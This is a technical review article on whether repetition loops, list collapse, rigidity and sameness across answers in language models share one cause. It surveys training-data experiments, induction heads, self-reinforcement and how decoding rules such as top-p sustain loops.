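# Do repetitive and rigid AI outputs come from one mechanism or several?

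## What counts as repetitive or rigid output, and what "one mechanism" could mean

A large language model may repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit, or go over the same doubtful fact for pages. Other outputs seem related even though no phrase recurs in them. For example, a model may keep using a familiar method after a user has asked for a different one, or give nearly the same answer each time someone asks it the same question. Researchers have mostly studied these behaviours separately, under names such as text degeneration, looping and mode collapse. Whether they share a cause inside the model is an open question. If they don't, a fix for one shouldn't be expected to help with the others.

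### Five kinds of output

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats the same sequence of words over and over within one output. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama models with parts removed to reduce computation, gives a typical example in which a text about a burial ground reaches the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and then repeats it without end.

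In a list collapse, a model keeps the list format but repeats the same entry. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They asked E2B, a small model in Google's Gemma 4 family, to name the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", still numbered correctly.

The same researchers saw a self-correction loop in the 31B model, the largest Gemma 4 model they tested. It could generate thousands of tokens about the title of one episode of *The Wire*, repeatedly proposing a title, rejecting it and writing that it would start over. The wording often changed between rounds. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping.

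Rigidity means keeping to a familiar approach when the instructions or evidence require a different one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that were given a simple problem but solved a more complicated, more familiar one instead, for instance by assuming a two-card setup that the problem didn't include. Asking a model to reconsider may not help. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models that wrote only short reasoning rarely found their own errors or any new solutions when prompted to reconsider, while models that wrote long reasoning did much better.

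Sameness across answers shows up only when someone compares separate outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected metaphors about time from many models and found that many began "Time is a river". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 50 answers from each of 15 newer models, and 604 of the 750 answers used the river metaphor. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example is extreme.

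### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one, which is added to the text, and the process repeats, so the model's output becomes part of its input. If the model has just written the same sentence three times, those copies are context for what it writes next, much as the user's question is.

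The simplest picking rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a temperature setting raises or lowers the chance of drawing less probable tokens. Many systems remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then samples from those.

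Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy (with natural logarithms) gives an effective number of options, which is exactly 3 for three equally likely ones. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated this number for the things their 750 answers compared time to, and got 6.23. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, it was 1.86. Entropy over ideas differs from entropy over next tokens, since two answers can both compare time to a river but have few other words in common. A model may therefore have fairly high entropy over next tokens but very low entropy over ideas.

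Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each MLP neuron, in the feed-forward part of a layer, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when active. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into next-token probabilities. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can estimate how much one head or neuron raised the probability of a given token, or remove its contribution and see what changes.

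Induction heads are a type of attention head that matters especially for loops. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if the text already contains "peaceful place" and "peaceful" appears again, an induction head makes "place" more likely to come next.

### A formal definition, and what it misses

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a repeating cycle as follows. Write w_t for the token at position t. The text has a cycle of length n if there is some point T such that

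w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T.

Before T anything may happen. From T on, each token equals the token n positions later, and the text is periodic.

Real outputs are finite, so researchers set thresholds for what counts as looping. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appears at least 20 times. Lazaridis and colleagues look for a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. These choices greatly affect the count. On the same 400 outputs, the Lazaridis detector flagged 74 and another group's flagged 181.

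The constellation list doesn't meet the formal definition, although any reader would call it repetitive. Entries 48 and 49 have different numbers, and the numbering never repeats, so no value of n makes the equation hold. Lazaridis and colleagues address this with a second test that removes the list markers and looks for four or more identical lines in a row.

Circling in varied wording is harder to catch because there may be no repeated string. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) gives it a separate label, for excessive reconsideration without a loop, and reserves the looping label for outputs that fall into recurring wording and also run to the length limit. An output that meets both descriptions gets the looping label. That rule is sensible for sorting outputs, but circling sometimes turns into a verbatim loop, and the rule hides this sequence, which may matter for the cause.

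Pipis and colleagues show this happening in a small reasoning model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, on a competition problem about pairing letters. The model derived the same fact repeatedly in different words, then repeated one statement without stopping. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in a model's internal states. The researchers grouped the states of the model's sentences into 200 clusters and followed the path from cluster to cluster. In a statement loop, the path began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, well before any of them recurred exactly. The point T in the definition therefore marks when the text becomes periodic, which can be long after the underlying repetition began.

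The definition doesn't help detect rigidity or sameness. Detecting rigidity requires comparing an output with what the user asked for, and detecting sameness requires comparing several outputs.

### Five levels at which a cause can be single or multiple

A mechanism, as the word is used here, is the set of internal parts and interactions that produce a behaviour, described at a stated level of detail. Two loops may have the same mechanism at one level of detail and different mechanisms at another. Five levels come up in the research:

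1. What training instilled. The training text may have been repetitive, or the model may have learned its task imperfectly. Pipis and colleagues favour imperfect learning as a key cause in reasoning models, because small models trained on a larger model's outputs loop far more than the larger model does.
2. What triggers an episode. A model can run into a problem it cannot solve, or a fact it does not have, or a calculation whose correct digits happen to repeat.
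3. Which components act, meaning the particular heads and neurons that push towards the repeated token.
4. What computation those components perform. Copying from earlier text is one candidate. Two different heads can both copy, and one head can take part in more than one computation.
5. What keeps the episode going once it has started.

It is easy to mistake several components for several mechanisms. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that runaway repetition comes from attention heads, neurons and internal features acting together, with no single faulty part. According to the survey, neurons in the middle layers detect the repeated pattern, neurons in later layers amplify the copying, and many of these neurons work downstream of induction heads. So the components may all belong to one computation.

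### Starting a loop and staying in it

Triggers and persistence need separate treatment for a mathematical reason as well. Lee and colleagues write R for the probability that a text enters a loop at all, and ρ for the highest probability, over all contexts in the loop, of staying in it for one more token. If the loop must last ℓ further tokens to dominate the output, then the probability of a dominated output is at most

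R × ρ^ℓ.

(Strictly, this covers a single stay in the loop. A text that leaves can fall back in, which adds another chance of a long stay.) Halving R halves the bound. Lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95, with ℓ at 100, cuts the second factor from about 0.37 to about 0.006. A small change in persistence can therefore affect the bound more than a large change in how often loops start.

Small changes can also prevent a loop from starting. Lee and colleagues located the position where each loop began, replaced two tokens there with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. Many loops evidently depend on which tokens the model picks at the start. But under greedy decoding about two fifths of the loops came back, so some contexts seem to lead into repetition by more than one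 path.

The rule that picks each token, which lies outside the network, helps sustain loops. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) study when a model already in a loop can still escape. Suppose every token of a loop has probability 0.95. Under plain sampling, the chance of the loop continuing for another hundred tokens is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, the loop token alone reaches the threshold, so the software discards every alternative and the loop is certain to continue. Chen and Wang fed eleven models text that repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated units left no way out at any point in the last ten repetitions, while with plain sampling none did. Because the researchers supplied the repetitions, these figures measure how hard loops are to leave, not how often models enter them.

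The loops that Duan and colleagues studied show why the level has to be named. They gave a range of models reasoning problems and long calculations, and found statement loops, in which the model repeats sentences of its reasoning, and numerical loops, in which it repeats digits. The two have different triggers. Statement loops tend to start when the model fails to find a solution but keeps going, and words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before the repetition begins. Numerical loops come from tasks such as calculating a square root to many decimal places, where a correct run of repeating digits fills the recent text and the model continues it.

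Model comparisons support the distinction. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in long reasoning fell into statement loops on 44.86% of the problems, compared with 0.76% for an ordinary instruction-following Qwen model of the same size. The two models' rates of numerical loops were close, at 17.14% and 19.04%.

Yet Duan and colleagues offer one account of why the model stays in either sort of loop. Attention concentrates on the very first tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once the recent text is repetitive, most of what the model attends to is repetition, which makes it more likely to produce more. Whether there is one mechanism or several therefore depends on the level being described, since two mechanisms trigger the loops but, if this account is right, one sustains them. The evidence for the account is that attention weights rise during the loop, but that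 rise could be a consequence of the loop.

### The rival answers

One view is that a single copying process causes all loops. Mahaut and Franzon, who dispute this view, trace it through earlier work. In this view, a model learns in training to continue patterns in its context, and induction heads and some specialised neurons do the copying. Each repetition of a sequence then raises the probability of another, an effect called self-reinforcement. The account explains well why loops are so hard to leave, but it explains less about the first repetition, when there is not yet much to copy.

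Other researchers attribute repetition to the training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes the best evidence for this view, a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that more repetitive training text went with more repetitive output. Blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training showed that the link was causal. Li and colleagues also argue that competing explanations, including self-reinforcement, all reduce to penalising repetition in the training data.

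These two answers could both be true, one as a claim about training and the other as a claim about computation. Repetitive data could teach a model to copy, and Vera Zúñiga cites studies that link repetition in the training text to whether induction heads form and how well they work.

Mahaut and Franzon argue that several processes interact. They got Pythia, a family of open research models, to produce identical loops in two ways, once after ordinary prose and once after a prompt that already contained the looped phrase twice. The model's confidence and some of the attention heads involved differed between the two cases, though other heads were active in both. This conflicts with the idea of a single copying process if different heads perform different computations, but comparing the heads cannot show on its own whether they do.

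The remaining answer is that loops start in different ways but share a later stage. Duan and colleagues give an account of this kind, as do Pipis and colleagues, who describe two routes into a loop. A model may be more likely to take an easy step that makes no progress than a hard one that does, or it may make the same small mistake each time a similar decision comes up. On either route, growing confidence in repeated text then acts as what they call a catalyst. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) plots a model's internal states as it repeats and finds that they gather in one region once repetition is established, but take no single route there. Even Mahaut and Franzon's two kinds of loop grow more alike in later cycles, so their evidence fits this answer about as well as it fits their own.

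All four answers are about text that repeats within one output. Applying any of them to rigidity or to sameness across answers would need a level of description at which those behaviours share something with loops. High confidence is too weak a candidate, because a model is also highly confident when it correctly completes a well-known proverb.

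## Training experiments and comparisons between trained models

If one feature of the training text caused all repetition, a single internal mechanism would be a natural guess. Researchers first looked for such a feature in the statistics of language, and later trained models on altered text to find it.

### High-inflow words

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) argues that language itself causes repetition, because many different words lead to the same next word, as "involved" and "interested" both tend to lead to "in". A word's inflow is the probability that it comes next after a given word, summed over every word in the vocabulary. A high-inflow word soon recurs in a text, and each time it does, the model may repeat the words that followed it last time.

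Fu and colleagues made the argument exact by replacing the language model with a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. For example, a chain might have three words, X, Y and Z, and a 10% chance that the text ends after any word. In a balanced chain, each word leads to each of the other two with probability 0.45, so every word has an inflow (the sum of the probabilities leading into it) of 0.9. In a skewed chain, X and Y each lead to Z with probability 0.8 and to one another with probability 0.1, while Z still leads to X and Y with probability 0.45 each. This raises the inflow of Z to 1.6.

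Suppose the current word is Z. The text completes the same two-word loop twice if the next four words are X Z X Z or Y Z Y Z. In the balanced chain, going from Z to X and back has probability 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2025. Doing so twice has probability 0.041, and including the equally likely loop through Y brings the total to 0.082. In the skewed chain, one round trip has probability 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.36, and the same calculation gives 0.259. The probabilities of leaving Z are the same in both chains, so the increase comes entirely from the higher probability of returning to Z.

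The general measure covers loops of every length. Write B for the table of transition probabilities between words, and m for the average number of words that can follow a given word. Then

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries, which give the chance of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, the time that two rounds of a k-step loop take. Dividing by mᵏ allows for the number of paths the text could have taken. With m equal to 2, R is 0.91 for the balanced chain and 1.16 for the skewed one. (Fu and colleagues call R an average repetition probability, but it is really an index and can exceed 1.)

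Inflow matters less under greedy decoding, because each word then has one fixed successor and both chains loop forever unless ending the text is the most probable step. A larger problem is that the proof extends from Markov chains to real models by assuming that their probabilities differ from the chain's only by small, independent random amounts that average zero. A model that copies from its context breaks this assumption, because its differences from the chain depend on the preceding text.

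The theory led to a remedy that partly worked. Fu and colleagues merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items, which lowers inflow. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, 18.0% of words had already occurred shortly before when pairs were merged, compared with 25.4% with temperature sampling alone.

### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trained GPT-2 models on text with different amounts of repetition. They scored each passage in five datasets by the share of its two-word sequences that were duplicates (one minus the ratio of distinct sequences to total sequences). They then sorted the passages by this score, split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text, and the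 models' greedy output had a duplicate rate more than ten times that of their training text.

Sorting can't establish a cause by itself, since repetitive passages may also differ in subject or style. So Li and colleagues trained further models on whole datasets while hiding repeated words from the attention layers. For each word sequence that recurred in a passage, the training software hid all of its occurrences with probability 0.6, choosing afresh for every layer. A control hid the same number of randomly chosen words. Nothing was hidden when the finished models wrote text. Duplicate two-word sequences then made up these shares of the greedy output:

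| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| FreeLaw (legal documents) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

In the control, hiding random words helped a little, but much less than the method being tested, so the improvement did not come only from making training harder.

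The experiment may not have removed repetition from the data. The repeated words were still in the passages, and the models still had to predict them, but they had much less opportunity to use the earlier copies. The experiment therefore mainly reduced practice in copying, so it supports the copying and data accounts of loops about equally well.

Less copying also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the random control. To see why, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, a quarter related to the passage's theme, and a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2, its predictions worsened noticeably only for the theme words. Copying evidently helps a model keep track of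 what a text is about, which would explain why training on normal prose encourages it.

The experiments also included a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Before further training, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in its output were duplicates. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a duplicate rate of 5.5%, lowered the figure to 15.1%. Training on instruction data made from Wikipedia text, with a duplicate rate of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the kind of answers they contain, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the attention experiment.

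### Whether the rival accounts reduce to one factor

Li and colleagues claim that rival remedies work only by penalising repetition in training. To test this, they took a remedy based on another explanation and applied it only to repeated words, then compared the result with applying it to the same number of randomly chosen words.

For high-inflow words, the results fit their claim. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31.1% of the training words and lowered the duplicate rate on Wikitext-103 from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a passage affected 8.1% of the words and lowered the rate nearly as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised the rate to 52.4%.

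Another possible cause is the usual training objective, which rewards predicting the next word and takes no account of how whole passages read. ScaleGrad, a remedy based on this view, changes training to favour words that are not yet in the context. Applied in full, it lowered the duplicate rate from 47.1% to 12.5%. Applied only to repeated words, which were 19% of the total, it lowered the rate to 17.5%. Applied to a random 19% of words, it lowered the rate to 23.0%, about four fifths of the improvement from targeting repeated words. Targeting repeated words therefore helps, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on it.

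The evidence on self-reinforcement is weaker. Li and colleagues point to sample texts from a model trained with repeated words hidden. The model repeats a few phrases in these samples but never enters an endless loop. They infer that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. That is plausible, but self-reinforcement could still keep a loop going once the model is running, even if it originates in training.

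Training that penalises repetition will reduce it whichever internal process produces it. A shared element among several remedies is therefore weak evidence that the problem has only one cause.

### Repetition within a passage and across the training set

Repetitive text could lead to loops through induction heads, which copy from earlier text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small two-layer transformers on artificial text to learn when these heads form. They varied the frequency and reliability of repetition separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat a token A after the pair A B has already occurred. Reliability is the probability that B then follows A again.

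Reliability turned out to matter more. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. With the two values swapped, the percentage is the same but no induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary between the two outcomes:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Rare repetition can still produce induction heads if it is very consistent. At a frequency of 0.01, for example, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.89.

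This may help explain why Li and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets could differ in how much they repeated even when the datasets had the same duplicate rate. A duplicate rate counts completed pairs, so it mixes frequency with reliability, and two datasets with the same rate could differ in how strongly they promote induction heads. Nobody has checked whether this accounts for the difference.

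Repetition alone wasn't enough for induction heads to form. In further artificial text, where each token was independent of the one before, none formed by the main measure even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of them. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on natural text, varying the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. Induction heads didn't form at 30%, and they grew stronger as the share rose. These experiments didn't measure how often the finished models looped.

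Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus a small portion of repeated documents. The repetition did little harm when the documents recurred only a few times, or when a tiny set of them recurred a great many times. The harm peaked in between, probably because the model could memorise the repeated documents but used much of its capacity to do so.

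Repeated data impaired copying more than overall prediction. With 3% repeated data at the worst rate of repetition, overall prediction fell to the level of a model up to 15% smaller. On a copying test made of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated eleven times, the model did as badly as one a third of its size. The score for induction heads also fell disproportionately, to the level of a model 32% smaller on average. In one small model at the worst point, seeing more copies of the paragraph didn't improve its predictions of the next copy. A one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" in the last three mentions of the Potters, while its counterpart trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%.

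"Repetitive training data" can therefore mean two things with opposite effects on copying. Repetition within a passage encourages induction heads, while repetition of documents across training can damage them. This suggests a test to help separate the data account from the copying account. If copying drives verbatim loops, models trained at Hernandez and colleagues' worst point should leave loops more easily than models trained on unique text, even though their training data were more repetitive overall. The researchers took their measurements on text they supplied, so their results don't show whether this happens.

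### Loops from imperfect learning

Small reasoning models loop far more than the larger models they learned from. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model that supplied its reasoning examples. Repetitive data can't easily explain this gap, so Pipis and colleagues point to imperfect learning.

To study how imperfect learning could produce loops, they trained transformers with about 85 million parameters on walks through small graphs. In each graph, a start node connects to a hub, and five branches lead from the hub to five end points, one of which is the goal. A training example lists the connections, names the start and the goal, and records a walk from one to the other.

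In the first experiment, the training walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner would reach the goal under greedy decoding, since 0.7 is larger than 0.3. But the correct step at the hub is hard to learn because it depends on which branch contains the goal. A model that can't tell the five branches apart gets the best training score by dividing the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. Jumping back still has probability 0.3, so it becomes the most probable step. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model can't distinguish n harder ones, each hard step gets (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding takes the easy step whenever p is larger than that.

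The trained models behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. They went back and forth between the start and the hub, and greedy decoding reached the goal 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter and the right one was easier to learn, the loops disappeared. Pipis and colleagues call this effect risk aversion. It doesn't depend on the transformer design, since any model trained to match probabilities would spread them the same way.

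The second experiment removed the hard step. The training walk picked a branch at random and, if it reached the wrong end point, went back to the start and tried again. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained models came close to this, but their small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same branches. The models visited their most frequent branch an average of 11.84 times per walk and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases.

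The most probable branch stayed the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits, and the second most probable branch stayed the same on 60.29%. Greedy decoding never writes the second choice into the text, so the model can't be copying that choice from its earlier output. Copying may add to the persistence of the top choice, but it can't be the only reason for the pattern.

Sampling affects the two kinds of loop differently. With persistent small errors, sampling at temperature 1 produced responses about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 against 29.9). With a hard step, responses were still 2.7 times as long as they should have been, even when the training walks had included some exploration of other branches. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches also fixed the persistent errors. The greedy loops disappeared, and the models always reached the goal.

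Pipis and colleagues also tested what happens once a loop has started. In the hard-step setting, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant however long the loop had lasted. They then made about one training example in a thousand a walk that went back and forth between the start and the hub without getting further. With these examples, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as the loop continued. A very small amount of looping text in training was therefore enough to make loops progressively harder to leave, but it had little effect on the model's behaviour early in a walk.

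This is some of the best evidence that starting a loop and staying in it can have separate training causes. The models looped without the extra examples, but their growing confidence depended on them. How far this carries over to large language models is uncertain. Their training text surely contains some passages that repeat without end, but it also contains a great deal of ordinary repetition that trains copying, and either could make a model more confident as it repeats. (Pipis and colleagues retrained the graph models after another researcher noticed an error in the handling of padding tokens. The main conclusions held, but some effects changed in size, including this growth in confidence in the persistent-errors setting.)

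### Different models trained on the same text

If the training text settled how a model repeats, different models trained on the same text should repeat in similar ways. Vera Zúñiga tested a version of this idea on 17 published models. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took its most probable next token, showing it only the latest two:

xₜ₊₁ = the token x with the highest probability given xₜ₋₁ and xₜ

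Some paths end in a token that repeats forever, such as a newline. The fixed-point fraction, φ, is the share of the 96 starts that end this way. Vera Zúñiga calls a model a funnel if φ is at least 0.30 and at least 30% of the starts end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

The most useful comparisons are between models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers from the same laboratory, while RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models, which carry forward a running summary of the text.

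| Model | φ | Share of starts ending at the most common endpoint | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-160m | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| gpt-neo-125m | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| rwkv-4-169m | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
| mamba-130m | 0.000 | 0.573 | "The" |
| pythia-410m | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline |

The first four models are similar in size, but only Pythia is a funnel. Before comparing pythia-160m with gpt-neo-125m, Vera Zúñiga committed to withdrawing his claim if they fell into the same class. The difference held across sizes. All four Pythia models he tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, were funnels, and none of the three GPT-Neo models was.

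He splits φ into two factors:

φ ≈ (share of starts that reach the most common endpoint) × (whether that endpoint continues itself)

For pythia-160m this is roughly 0.432 × 1. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, more starts reach the newline, but the second factor is close to 0 because a newline doesn't lead to another newline. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text largely determines where paths go, while something else about the trained model determines whether they stay there. The second claim has better support than the first. Six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models share the newline as their main endpoint, but the four similar-sized models in the table have three different endpoints despite being trained on the same text.

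A low φ also doesn't mean that a model avoids repetition. The number of token pairs is finite, and each pair always leads to the same next pair, so every path eventually enters a cycle, even if it takes a long time. The measure distinguishes a single repeating token from longer cycles and long wandering, but it isn't very informative about repeated sentences.

Vera Zúñiga used the same endpoints to check the high-inflow theory. The paths seem to end at common tokens, whatever their inflow. The endpoints of 12 of the 13 models suitable for the test were in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When he compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model.

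A comparison of models trained on different text was less informative. Pythia also has a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. At 410 million parameters, both versions were funnels, with φ at 0.458 and 0.427. But the version without duplicates went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, so it still saw many documents twice. Hernandez and colleagues also found that repeated documents do serious harm only within a certain range of repetition, so the lack of a difference is hard to interpret.

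Vera Zúñiga acknowledges other limits of the census. It compares existing models without changing them, so it can't overturn Li and colleagues' experiments. Pythia and GPT-Neo may differ in their training schedule, data order and tokenizer, and any of these might explain the result. Pythia is also the only funnel family among the Pile-trained models he could test. Finally, the result holds only for unprompted models that see two tokens at a time. Putting nine tokens of text in front can change a model's class, and when the window grew to 16 tokens, φ fell to zero in four of the six models he tried. Real loops happen in much longer contexts, where there is far more earlier text to copy.

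### From causes in training to the number of mechanisms

Finding a single training cause wouldn't show that there is a single internal mechanism. Li and colleagues hid repeated words separately at every layer, which could have weakened many different heads and neurons at once, whether or not they perform the same computation. Conversely, risk aversion and persistent errors arise from different training problems, but the same attention heads might return the model to a familiar path in both cases. The graph experiments tracked the models' choices and probabilities, which can't show whether the same heads are involved.

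Training experiments are better at showing that two behaviours are separate than that they are connected. If a change in training removes one behaviour and leaves another intact, the two can't depend on exactly the same learned parts. The experiment with one-in-a-thousand looping examples comes close to this. The graph models looped whether or not training included those examples, but they grew more confident only when it did. Removing two behaviours with a single change is weaker evidence that they are connected, especially if the change also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as hiding repeated words did.

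None of these experiments measured rigidity or sameness across answers. Researchers could start by training two models that differ only in whether repeated words are hidden during training, then comparing them on looping, rigidity and sameness across answers. If the model trained with repeated words hidden didn't loop but still gave nearly the same answer every time, learning to copy within a passage would be an unlikely source of that sameness.

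## Measuring a model while it repeats

Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and record what it computes as a loop develops. The simplest measurement is the probability of one more repetition. Researchers give the model a text containing some number of copies of a passage and record the probability the model assigns to each token in the next copy.

### Self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and compared each token's probability with its probability in the first copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising until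 it levelled off.

The effect appears even when the repeated text is meaningless. Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, from books and from random draws of vocabulary, and found it in all three. Real sentences started with higher probabilities, which rose to a higher level in fewer repetitions. Greedy decoding tends to write high-probability sentences, the kind that reinforce fastest.

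Small differences in token probability have large effects over a whole loop. Suppose a loop is 25 tokens long, about the average that Mahaut and Franzon recorded in two of their three Pythia models. If each token has probability 0.95, the chance of repeating the loop once more is 0.95 to the power of 25, or 28%. If each token has probability 0.999, the chance is 98%.

| Probability per token | Chance of one more round | Chance of five more rounds | Average further rounds |
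|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 88% | 39 |

The last column assumes that the probabilities stay constant. If they keep rising fast enough, a loop can in principle last forever even under plain sampling. Chen and Wang prove that this has a positive probability only when the chances of leaving add up to a finite total over all future rounds. For example, if the chance of leaving in round j is 1/j, starting from round 2, the chance of still being in the loop after round N is 1/N, which shrinks to zero. If the chance of leaving is 1/j² instead, the chance of still being in the loop never falls below one half.

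Results for ScaleGrad, the remedy that favours words not yet in the context, suggest that a remedy can prevent many loops without removing the process that sustains them. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ScaleGrad lowered the share of duplicate sentences in a model's greedy output from 14.5% to 5.2%. But when they fed the improved model repeated sentences, its confidence still rose with almost every copy. Their own remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to give each copy half the probability of the one before. After this training, confidence fell as copies accumulated, and duplicate sentences made up 2.9% of the output.

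Self-reinforcement also depends on where in the text the researcher measures it. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that, at a position set apart from the repeated block, the probability of a repeated word first rises and then falls as repetitions increase. In ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, it was 0.294 with three repetitions and 0.260 with thirty. Yet total attention to the repeated block kept growing in three of the four models examined. More attention to repeated text doesn't guarantee a higher probability of repeating it, so explanations of loops based on attention weights call for caution. The finding doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who measured directly after the repeated text, where a loop continues.

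### Entry, persistence and escape

The bound R × ρ^ℓ separates the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Lee and colleagues go on to show what determines persistence under top-p sampling. For a given context in the loop, write a for the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and e for the total probability of the other tokens that top-p keeps. They call e the escape mass. The chance of staying in the loop for one more token is then

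ρ = a / (a + e).

So two models can give the loop token the same probability and still differ in persistence. Suppose both give it 0.85 and top-p is 0.9. The first model gives 0.10 to a single alternative. Top-p keeps both tokens, so ρ is 0.85/0.95, or 0.895. The second model spreads its remaining 0.15 thinly over thousands of tokens. Top-p keeps only enough of them to reach 0.9, so e is about 0.05 and ρ is about 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. If every token in a 25-token cycle were like this, the chance of another round would be 6% in the first model and 24% in the second.

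Lee and colleagues use the split to explain why removing parts of a model makes it loop more. After they removed some attention heads and feed-forward units from a Llama model and briefly retrained it, looping rose from 5.9% to 12.4% of outputs under sampling and from 26.6% to 63.1% under greedy decoding. They argue that the smaller model enters loops more often because it gives some probability to words the original model would reject, and stays in them longer because one choice dominates where several were nearly equal before.

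Their direct measurement of persistence tests only part of this argument. They supplied ten copies of a sentence and calculated ρ, but counted every other token as a possible escape, including those that top-p would discard. This makes ρ the probability of the loop token, which Xu and colleagues had plotted. The measurement confirms that training can slow self-reinforcement, but it can't show how much of the extra looping comes from entry and how much from persistence.

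### Repetition as a fallback under uncertainty

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose in *From Loops to Oops* that a model starts repeating itself when it doesn't know enough to continue, and that repetition is one of several fallbacks, along with inventing facts.

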